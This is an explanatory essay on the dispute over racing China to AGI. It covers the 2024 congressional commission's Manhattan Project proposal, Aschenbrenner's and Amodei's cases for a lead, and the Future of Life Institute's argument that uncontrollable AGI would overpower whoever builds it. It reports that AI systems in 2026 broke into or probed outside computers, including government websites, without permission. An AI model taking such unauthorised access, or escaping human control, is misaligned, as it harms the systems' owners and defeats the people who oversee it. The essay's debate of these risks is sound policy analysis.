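# The Dispute over Racing China to AGI and an AGI Manhattan Project

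## The 2024 recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project and what followed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one or the other, which raises two conflicting worries for governments. A rival country might get there first and use the system to dominate everyone else. Or whoever builds it might cause a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

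In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Both sides of the dispute now use "AGI Manhattan Project" to mean a state-funded, state-directed crash programme to build AGI before a rival does.

The best-known opposition came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its spokesmen in this dispute are two of its founders, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Tegmark replied to the commission that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes.

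### What the commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner who spent two decades working in Congress, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers approved closer trade but wanted someone to keep watch on China and on the executive branch. Party leaders in the two chambers appoint the commission's twelve members. It holds about six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and sends Congress an annual report of some 800 pages.

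The commission only advises Congress, which may ignore all its recommendations. It has no programme money to distribute and no power to make rules. Some of its ideas are taken up, though. Kuiken traces the BIOSECURE Act, a measure against Chinese biotechnology suppliers, to the commission.

The USCC sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November 2024. The commissioners marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important, and the first of these was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, including its sections on online imports and export controls, so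 the vote is slightly weaker evidence of support for the AGI programme than it may seem.

One of the recommendation's two specific measures was to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, and corresponding funding, to buy from leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally grants money a year at a time, but a multiyear contract lets an agency commit to purchases several years ahead. That matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

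The other measure was a "DX" rating. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the US government can rate orders for defence purposes, and a supplier generally has to accept a rated order and fill it ahead of ordinary commercial business. DX is the higher of the two ratings, above DO, and the Defense Department reserves it for a small number of programmes of the highest national urgency, such as the Trident nuclear missile. The commissioners wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give DX status to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". If a maker of electrical transformers had a two-year waiting list, for example, a data centre for the AGI programme would go to the front of it, ahead of commercial customers and most of the armed forces' own orders.

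The recommendation is brief. The commissioners did not specify a budget or a deadline, and they did not say which agency would run the programme, who would own the resulting system, or how anyone would keep control of it.

The recommendation is also less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. In an interview with Axios in early 2025, Kuiken said that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had themselves been contracts with industry. That history is only partly right. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the wartime plants under contract, but the Army directed the work, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. The commission's two measures would provide money and priority but not government direction. The commissioners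 left open whether the state would run an AGI project or only be its largest customer.

### Why the commissioners wanted it

On the day of publication, Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner, justified the recommendation to Reuters with an empirical claim: "China is racing towards AGI".

Kuiken gave a different reason. He told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, arguing that the United States should assume it might discover at any time that China was further ahead than it had thought. He said the country should act now rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce this. By the time of the interview, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had startled American observers with a model close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, called the timing of that disclosure "really quite helpful" as the new administration considered tighter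 export controls.

Helberg's argument depends on evidence that China is racing to AGI, while Kuiken's is a precaution that would still apply if there were no such evidence. This makes Kuiken's argument harder to refute, but it also means that nothing China does or refrains from doing could count against it, which is awkward in an argument for such a large programme.

Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them, but he did not say whether any government could control AGI.

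### Lovely's reading of the report

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full report on the day it came out, looking for evidence behind Helberg's claim, and found none. In 793 pages he counted only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend racing to build it. He added that this does not prove China isn't racing, but that a commission with solid evidence would presumably have printed it.

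The USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where evidence of a Chinese AGI programme ought to appear, mentions neither such a programme nor the term AGI in its comparison of the two countries' AI. The commissioners compare chips, computing power, cloud services and models, and judge the United States to be ahead in most of these. They cite Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, who said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers. They also cite analysts who thought, by June 2024, that two Chinese models matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. They do describe a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

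Lovely also collected technical errors, at least two of which are easy to confirm. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed (ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5). They also say that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which does not describe anything such models do. Lovely quotes another sentence that calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". He is wrong, however, that the report has 344 endnotes. The notes in this chapter alone pass 210 by its twenty-eighth page, so the total for all ten chapters must be far higher.

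The errors are weak evidence against the conclusion, since a person can confuse product names and still be right that AGI is near or that it matters who builds it first. They are stronger evidence against the commission's account of how it works. Leland Miller, another commissioner, told ChinaTalk that staff often push back when a claim lacks support, and that what the commission publishes is "evidence-based". Much of the chapter fits that description, with pages of figures on semiconductor plants and data centres, but the commissioners' top-ranked recommendation had the least research behind it.

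The more serious fault is the definition of AGI, which, as Lovely noticed, is inconsistent. It describes a system "as good as" humans in every domain, which is roughly AGI in the ordinary sense, but also one that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Congress could have voted for the programme without knowing which of the two it was ordering. The difference would also matter to whoever ran the programme, because a crash programme needs a defined endpoint. On the weaker reading, the contractors could stop once they had built something like a very capable colleague, whereas on the stronger one they would have to continue until no human expert could match the system at anything, which is where the worry about loss of control is greatest.

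The commission's staff have not corrected the wording since. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper from March, Luong (2026) repeats both halves of the definition, though she usefully contrasts AGI with the Chinese term often translated as AGI. According to Luong, "general AI" in Chinese documents means broadly capable systems that serve aims such as manufacturing productivity, without implying that they match human intelligence. Readers who treat the two terms as equivalent will see Chinese plans for AGI where there may be none.

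### What Congress and the White House did

Congress does not appear to have created or funded the programme. The closest it has come is a provision in the annual defence authorization act, through which, Kuiken told ChinaTalk, a good deal of China policy becomes law. In the act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study the technical paths that might lead to AGI, what adversaries are doing along those paths, and how the department should adopt and govern such systems. The provision puts AGI into US defence law and requires the committee to write a report, but it includes neither the contracts nor the DX rating that the commission had asked for.

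The phrase "Manhattan Project" caught on more than the proposal did. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs. In the order, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison is partly apt, because the department's national laboratories descend in part from the wartime project, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge most directly, and Trump wrote of a race for technological dominance.

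The Genesis Mission, however, is a programme to use AI for research across many sciences, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department is to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Trump's order does not make AGI the goal. It also makes the work subject to whatever money Congress appropriates, which is not the same as a wartime budget. Despite the comparison, the order is therefore not proof that the United States has adopted the commission's plan.

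Officials in Washington may also have felt little pressure to fund the commission's version because private companies were already spending so much on AI. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers (though she notes another estimate that puts Chinese spending at up to $98 billion). On these figures, the four American companies were spending the cost of a Manhattan Project roughly every month. Public money would add comparatively little to that, but the state could also provide priority access to scarce equipment and control over the work. Of these two, the commission asked only for priority access.

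By September 2026 the argument in Washington had moved to whether AI companies should slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this happened. AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into or probed outside computers, including government websites, without permission. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax". On 19 September he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar, and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth.

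Ten days later, on 29 September, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence", and Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

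Judging by the accord, the president's Super Intelligence Force differs from the crash programme recommended in 2024, despite its name. Under the commission's plan, the government would pay companies to go faster and give their orders priority. Under the accord, companies keep building at their own expense and pace, and agree to let outsiders check their work. The government neither buys AGI nor directs anyone to build it. The comparison with 2024 would begin to hold if the task force acquired a budget and contracts for building such systems.

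### The commission's later reports

The commission stopped asking for the programme, at least in public. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, dated 18 November 2025, has 28 recommendations, again with ten at the top and a unanimous vote of twelve. None of the ten, as published, mentions AGI. The main one on AI would have the Commerce Department require tracking technology in export-controlled chips to detect smuggling. It would also replace a "sell" model with a "rent" model, in which users in China could use advanced chips above a certain threshold only through the cloud, and the provider would have to know who they were and report suspicious activity. A proposal lower down the list covers robots and other autonomous systems. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* summarises it as trade investigations into cheap Chinese robots, leadership on international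 standards and wider export controls.

The second of the ten recommendations of 2025 is classified. The commissioners disclose only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". Outsiders cannot reach a firm verdict because they cannot tell whether it is about AGI.

The USCC reused the national-mission format for another technology in 2025, when it asked Congress to set a "Quantum First" goal, with significant funding, of gaining an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. The commission wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing to develop" quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had reasoned the same way about AGI the year before, but this time the commission openly called the claim a presumption. Lovely would have had much less to criticize if the commission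 had written the same sentence about AGI in 2024.

During 2026 the commission turned its attention to data. Luong argues that Chinese companies are pursuing a different theory of how a country comes to lead in AI. They release models openly and cheaply, spread them through factories and logistics, and collect industrial data that American companies cannot easily match. If she is right, a project to reach one decisive capability first would not address that side of the competition. By August 2026 Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme two years earlier, was the commission's vice chair. He told Reuters that month that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网.

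The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, takes the same approach. One chapter covers how China turns data into assets, and another covers its bid to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. The summary of the report's 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) contains no AGI programme, although the commission wanted the government to fund a race to AGI in 2024. The commission now wants Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download) to undergo independent security reviews and receive time-limited authorisation before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing capacity that the United States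 needs. A "US data initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data.

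## The case for reaching AGI before China

The commissioners never argued at any length that winning a race to AGI would be worth what it cost. Other people had already done so. The fullest argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version that October. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

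1. AGI will lead quickly to superintelligence, and a state that has superintelligence will have a decisive military and economic advantage over every state that doesn't.
2. Someone will build it, whatever any one country decides.
3. An authoritarian government that got there first could make its rule permanent.
4. So democracies must get there first.
5. They should also get there well ahead, because a government with a comfortable lead can afford to stop and fix safety problems, while a government in a close race can't.

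People who accept the fifth step, without denying that AI is dangerous, think a country needs a lead to be able to act cautiously. They think a country that gives up its lead for the sake of safety will lose the lead without becoming safe.

### Aschenbrenner on what a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, until it fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

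His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, relies on the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 killed and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 killed and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

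Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. Once AI systems can do AI research, he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of systems quickly builds a better one. The leading country would then have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If the explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

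Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent too. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

The Gulf War only partly supports this argument, because the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and troops already trained to use them. A country that was a year ahead in software would still have to design, test and manufacture new weapons before the other side caught up. Aschenbrenner admits that there will be frictions, and relies instead on capabilities that need little manufacturing, such as superhuman hacking. The first step of the argument therefore depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes and how soon it starts.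 Kannegieter (2024) questioned the timing, arguing in Lawfare, a national security publication, that the claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner does more than the commissioners did to argue that China could compete. He says Chinese factories could already make chips good enough for AI in 2024, at perhaps two to three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance. He expects electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips will, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought American laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal their better algorithms, and that the top-level recipe for training a leading model could be explained in an hour's phone call. Worse, in his view, China might steal a finished AGI and run its own intelligence explosion with less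 caution. His most urgent demand is therefore for the laboratories to lock down their secrets, which he puts ahead of going faster.

None of that shows that China is trying to build AGI, and he doesn't claim it does. He writes that the United States should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort, because the Chinese Communist Party will notice the same advances Washington does. Kuiken reasoned similarly. Of the five steps, the claim that someone will build superintelligence regardless has the least argument behind it. Tegmark says people in this camp typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable "because of X", so their own company or country had better be the one to build it.

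### The argument from permanent authoritarian rule

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which no past dictatorship has been, by removing the ordinary ways of ending one. Dictators have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire, police who can look away, and generals who can stage a coup. With superintelligence, a leader could instead rely on robotic soldiers and police that obey him perfectly. AI systems loyal to him could also assess every citizen for dissent, using lie detection that hardly ever failed.

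If this is right, losing the race would be far worse than losing an ordinary war, which countries can recover from. Nobody could recover from a tyranny that can't fall, so even a small chance of one might justify taking large risks to avoid it.

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants democracies to win because free countries can find and correct their mistakes. That is a better reason than "our values are better", but it is also a reason to fear any government with an obedient robot army. He acknowledges this, writing of the "terrible temptation" the power would present to whoever held it. He trusts old institutions such as courts and the constitution to guard against that temptation on the American side.

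The argument also assumes that the dictator controls the AI. If China built a superintelligence that it couldn't control, the result would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't be permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody yet knows how to control superhuman AI reliably. He thinks the leading country may need to delay for, say, six months during the intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A two-year lead would allow it to do either, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and fear of China would pressure it to continue at full speed.

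He calls the alternative, a treaty, fanciful. The Soviet Union and the United States could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all. Anyone who secretly broke it could overpower everyone else, so neither side would trust the other to hold back. He would negotiate later, once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would then offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they would accept limits on dangerous uses and rules on safety.

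Most of these arguments depend on the same assumption, that AI will progress so fast that a lead of months is decisive, which would make the lead worth having and a treaty hopeless. If progress is slower and other countries have time to respond, the lead is worth less and a country would gain less by cheating, so a treaty begins to look possible. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion should therefore also doubt the case against agreements.

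Aschenbrenner also doesn't explain why a two-year lead would be enough. That depends on how hard the control problem is, which he can't know. The American lead may also be shorter than two years. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, cites experts who put it at a few months. If they are right, then by Aschenbrenner's own account the two countries are already in a race too close for anyone to be careful.

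He also concedes, mostly in a footnote, that a country about to fall permanently behind has a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres first. A longer lead allows more time for safety work but also gives the rival more reason to attack early.

### His forecast of a government project

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge, and in *IV. The Project* he presents this as a prediction rather than a recommendation. He thought it would respond to AI as it did to Covid in early 2020, when officials ignored an exponential curve for weeks, then shut down the country and spent trillions. In 2026 or 2027, after some frightening demonstration such as an AI autonomously hacking critical systems, people in Washington would start to ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. They would have one by 2027 or 2028, and the intelligence explosion would follow within about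 a year, with superintelligence by 2030.

He doesn't think this requires nationalisation, though he allows that it might happen. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's arrangements with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The commission's plan, which came five months later, had the same name and some of the same contracting arrangements, but it didn't include a merger, a secure site or anyone in command.

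His reasons for wanting the state involved are mostly about security, control and safety rather than speed. He argues that only intelligence agencies can protect an AGI from Chinese spies. He also argues that the head of a start-up shouldn't command something more powerful than a nuclear arsenal, and might even be able to use it to overthrow the government. He thinks competing companies would each be afraid to pause for safety, whereas a single project could choose to give up some of its lead. He isn't confident the government would do the job well, but he is confident that the alternative is worse. These reasons all concern who should build superintelligence. A reader could accept all of them and still think that nobody should build it, or could want to beat China but leave the work to private companies.

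More than two years on, the forecast has a mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as the stakes became clear, but Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls. The frightening demonstrations arrived on schedule in the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke into outside computers. They alarmed the company heads, but the president called their fears a hoax. Aschenbrenner seems to have been right about the trigger but, so far, not about the response, although his window for the project runs until the end of 2028.

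He also had money at stake. The New Atlantis notes that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, and by October 2025, when Fortune (2025) profiled him, it was a $1.5 billion hedge fund. An investor who tells governments to spend trillions on AI may profit if they do. That is a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't refute him, since someone who believed the essays would have good reason to start such a fund.

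### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that "powerful AI", the term he uses instead of AGI, could do, especially in medicine and in poor countries. He is less optimistic about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and some reason to fear the opposite, because it will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms.

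His "current guess" at how to get it is an entente strategy, a name he takes from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which is the "stick". As the "carrot", it would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition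 in return for the benefits. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want to bargain with China from strength, but they would offer different terms. Aschenbrenner would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei hopes that democracies will use better AI to get uncensored information past authoritarian governments, and he imagines every dissident having an AI adviser that no dictator can block. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a sympathetic commentary, says the new part of his proposal is the combination of two steps, in which AI's benefits first persuade autocracies to stop competing and AI then defeats their censorship. This is also the part most likely to put off a Chinese leader, who may prefer to keep racing if giving up means slowly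 losing power at home.

Amodei thought the strategy would take close cooperation between companies and governments and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance the two inducements. In his account of it, he didn't discuss whether the coalition would control the AI that gave it its superiority. Tegmark's reply, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the strategy as contrary to America's security interests, largely because of this problem of control.

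Anthropic has since turned the idea into a policy programme, with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. Democracies then write the rules, and Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed in this scenario. In the other, the United States does nothing, Chinese companies catch up or overtake, and the best models automate repression. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it stands to gain from the controls it asks for. Amodei was still asking for them in September 2026, in an essay where he also called on the industry to slow down.

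### The charge that restraint cedes advantage

People who want to win the race have a standard reply to calls to end it. FLI has heard that reply since March 2023, when it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

Critics of a pause in AI development brought up China and other adversaries almost at once. The investor Bill Ackman wrote on Twitter that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up", and that delaying the Manhattan Project and letting the Nazis catch up would have been a mistake. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told the Australian Financial Review in April that a pause would "simply benefit China". In May John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference, "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop". Bill Gates asked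 in comments to Reuters who was supposed to stop, and whether every country would agree to. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

In October 2025, FLI asked for a narrower and longer-lasting measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, replied on X that the statement was too vague to become policy. His objection was not about China, but by then the government was making the China argument itself. Four weeks after FLI's statement, Trump warned that China could overtake the United States if each American state wrote its own AI rules, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation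 Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he got the same answer FLI had received three years earlier. Leavy (2026) called his plan "a gift to China" in the headline of an UnHerd piece.

These critics tend to run three arguments together. Each needs different premises, and they fare very differently if AGI turns out to be uncontrollable.

### "China would catch up"

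Ackman and Schmidt make the simplest argument, which is that if the United States pauses AI development, China will continue and close the gap. This assumes that China would not pause too and is close enough behind to catch up during the pause. A six-month pause would erase a lead of a few months, but not one of several years.

The argument against a pause also assumes that China could keep up its pace without American progress to learn from, a premise that critics of a pause rarely defend. A scholar of international relations and technology contends in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) that slowing AI in the United States would slow it in China too. Some of the evidence for this comes from people who want to race. If Chinese companies advance by stealing American algorithms and distilling American models, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say, a pause would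 leave them with less to take. They would probably catch up, but they would find it much harder to get ahead by copying. The argument against a pause is stronger if Chinese laboratories are making real advances of their own, which is an empirical question whose answer may change from year to year.

Lastly, the case assumes that being ahead when AGI arrives is valuable. This premise fails if AGI can't be controlled. A country that finished first would gain no decisive advantage because it wouldn't control what it had built, and the same would be true of China if it used the pause to finish first. A lead would still be valuable before anyone finishes, for example as leverage in negotiations over stopping.

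Aschenbrenner would insist that there is a middle case, in which AGI can't be controlled yet but could be with another year or two of work. A lead is valuable in that case, but only if whoever has it uses the time to do that work.

### "Only the cautious would obey"

Sherman's remark and Gates's question raise a different problem, which would exist even if China were far behind. A pause binds only the developers who agree to it, and they are likely to be the most careful ones. The lead would then pass to the least careful, which could be China, another country or a private group.

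This argument assumes that nobody can check and enforce the pause, and that whoever ignores it is more dangerous than whoever obeys. It is very strong against a voluntary pause by a few companies, but weaker against FLI's 2023 letter, which called for a verifiable pause covering all the key developers and for governments to impose one if companies wouldn't. To extend the argument to an enforced ban, critics have to add something like Aschenbrenner's claim that cheating would be too easy and too tempting.

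Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying a Chinese one, Global Times, so its commentary is evidence of little beyond what Chinese state media want to say. Even so, the commentary echoes the American fear that the other side would cheat. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, says of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running".

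If AGI can't be controlled, both premises still hold, and the second becomes more worrying, since a reckless developer anywhere would endanger everyone. But they no longer support racing, because an uncontrolled American AGI would protect no one, even if it were finished a month before an uncontrolled Chinese one. They instead support inspections, limits on chips, and perhaps threats against whoever breaks the rules. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a hawkish article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" to win the race but concedes that existential risks "remain for any winner".

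### "Slowing AI costs ordinary strength"

The last argument doesn't depend on AGI. AI that is far below human level in most respects can still write software, find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, guide drones and raise productivity. A country that holds AI back gives up some of this, and after ten years it would be poorer and weaker than a rival that didn't. Andreessen mostly argues along these lines. He dismisses the idea that AI might kill everyone, and wants the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can" to increase growth and beat China. Anthropic's fear of automated repression doesn't depend on AGI either, since a government can do a lot of surveillance with much less capable AI.

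The argument needs only two premises. Few people now dispute the first, that AI short of AGI matters for national power. The disagreement is over the second, that measures against AGI would also slow ordinary AI. FLI argues that countries can stop short of AGI and keep Tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This distinction is hard to write into a rule because the same companies, data centres and training methods produce both, and a limit loose enough to spare every useful product may be too loose to prevent AGI. For example, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which covered models more powerful than GPT-4, would have done little harm, but a permanent pause at that level would have ruled out every leading model that companies and armies use today.

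This argument holds even if AGI can't be controlled. It also gives the least support to the commission's recommendation, because someone who believes it should want cheap electricity, good chips and quick adoption by businesses and the armed forces, but has no particular reason to want a crash programme to build AGI.

### The Trump administration's position

Trump has used these arguments selectively. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces his policy from January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight and ordered a plan to sustain American dominance. The plan came out that July. David Sacks, the investor who coordinated it, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), a hostile opinion piece.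 In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order a few hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune, 2026). An order he signed in June let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

Trump made his plainest statements in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The next day, in Ireland, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September, on a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he told a conference that robots were not going to take over the world. Huang also thinks the risks are overblown, and a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales. At the United Nations the following week, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Sputnik, citing Reuters, reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives,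 said on 22 September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. Before their talks on 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI safety. On 26 September, after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him on why he wouldn't work with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

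Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think the United States should use a clear lead to offer the other side a deal, and Aschenbrenner thinks the lead would also allow a delay on safety grounds. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", and treats this as a reason neither to bargain nor to slow down. He accepts their argument for winning but not their view of what the winner should do with the lead. That is consistent with his belief that loss of control is a fantasy, but it means that nobody can defend his policy by saying that a lead gives time for safety, because he doesn't intend to use it that way.

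Trump's allies spent much of September questioning the companies' motives. Garekar quotes Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI czar, accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks added that AI companies faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump complained that regulation would drive the same companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", so he and Sacks can't both be right about whom the rules would help. Sacks did make a fair point that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

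The administration has also slowed AI development once itself. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It used export control law because it had no AI safety law to rely on.

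## The Future of Life Institute's case that the race defeats itself

Trump assumes that whoever wins the race to AGI will hold the power it brings, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei mostly agree. FLI's founders disagree, though they accept much of the case for racing. They expect AGI fairly soon, think it could overpower a state, and understand why governments want it. But they argue that the first country to build it would lose power along with everyone else, so being first would be worth nothing.

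Tegmark and Aguirre reach that conclusion for different reasons. Tegmark argues that AGI will arrive before anyone has learned to control it. Aguirre goes further and argues that people could hardly control a superintelligence however long they prepared. A long enough lead would, in principle, answer Tegmark's argument but not Aguirre's.

### AGI before control

In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark (2024) replied to Amodei's entente strategy in the same month that Amodei proposed it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly to beat China, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. In his view, people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it, so whichever side finishes will be unable to control its AGI and will lose power to it. He therefore calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, in which the winner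 ends up better off than the loser.

If the claims about control and takeover are true, even a country with no competitors would lose by building AGI. A hasty race between two countries would still be dangerous if the claims were false, but one country might win it. Competition with China matters to the argument because it leaves less time for safety work.

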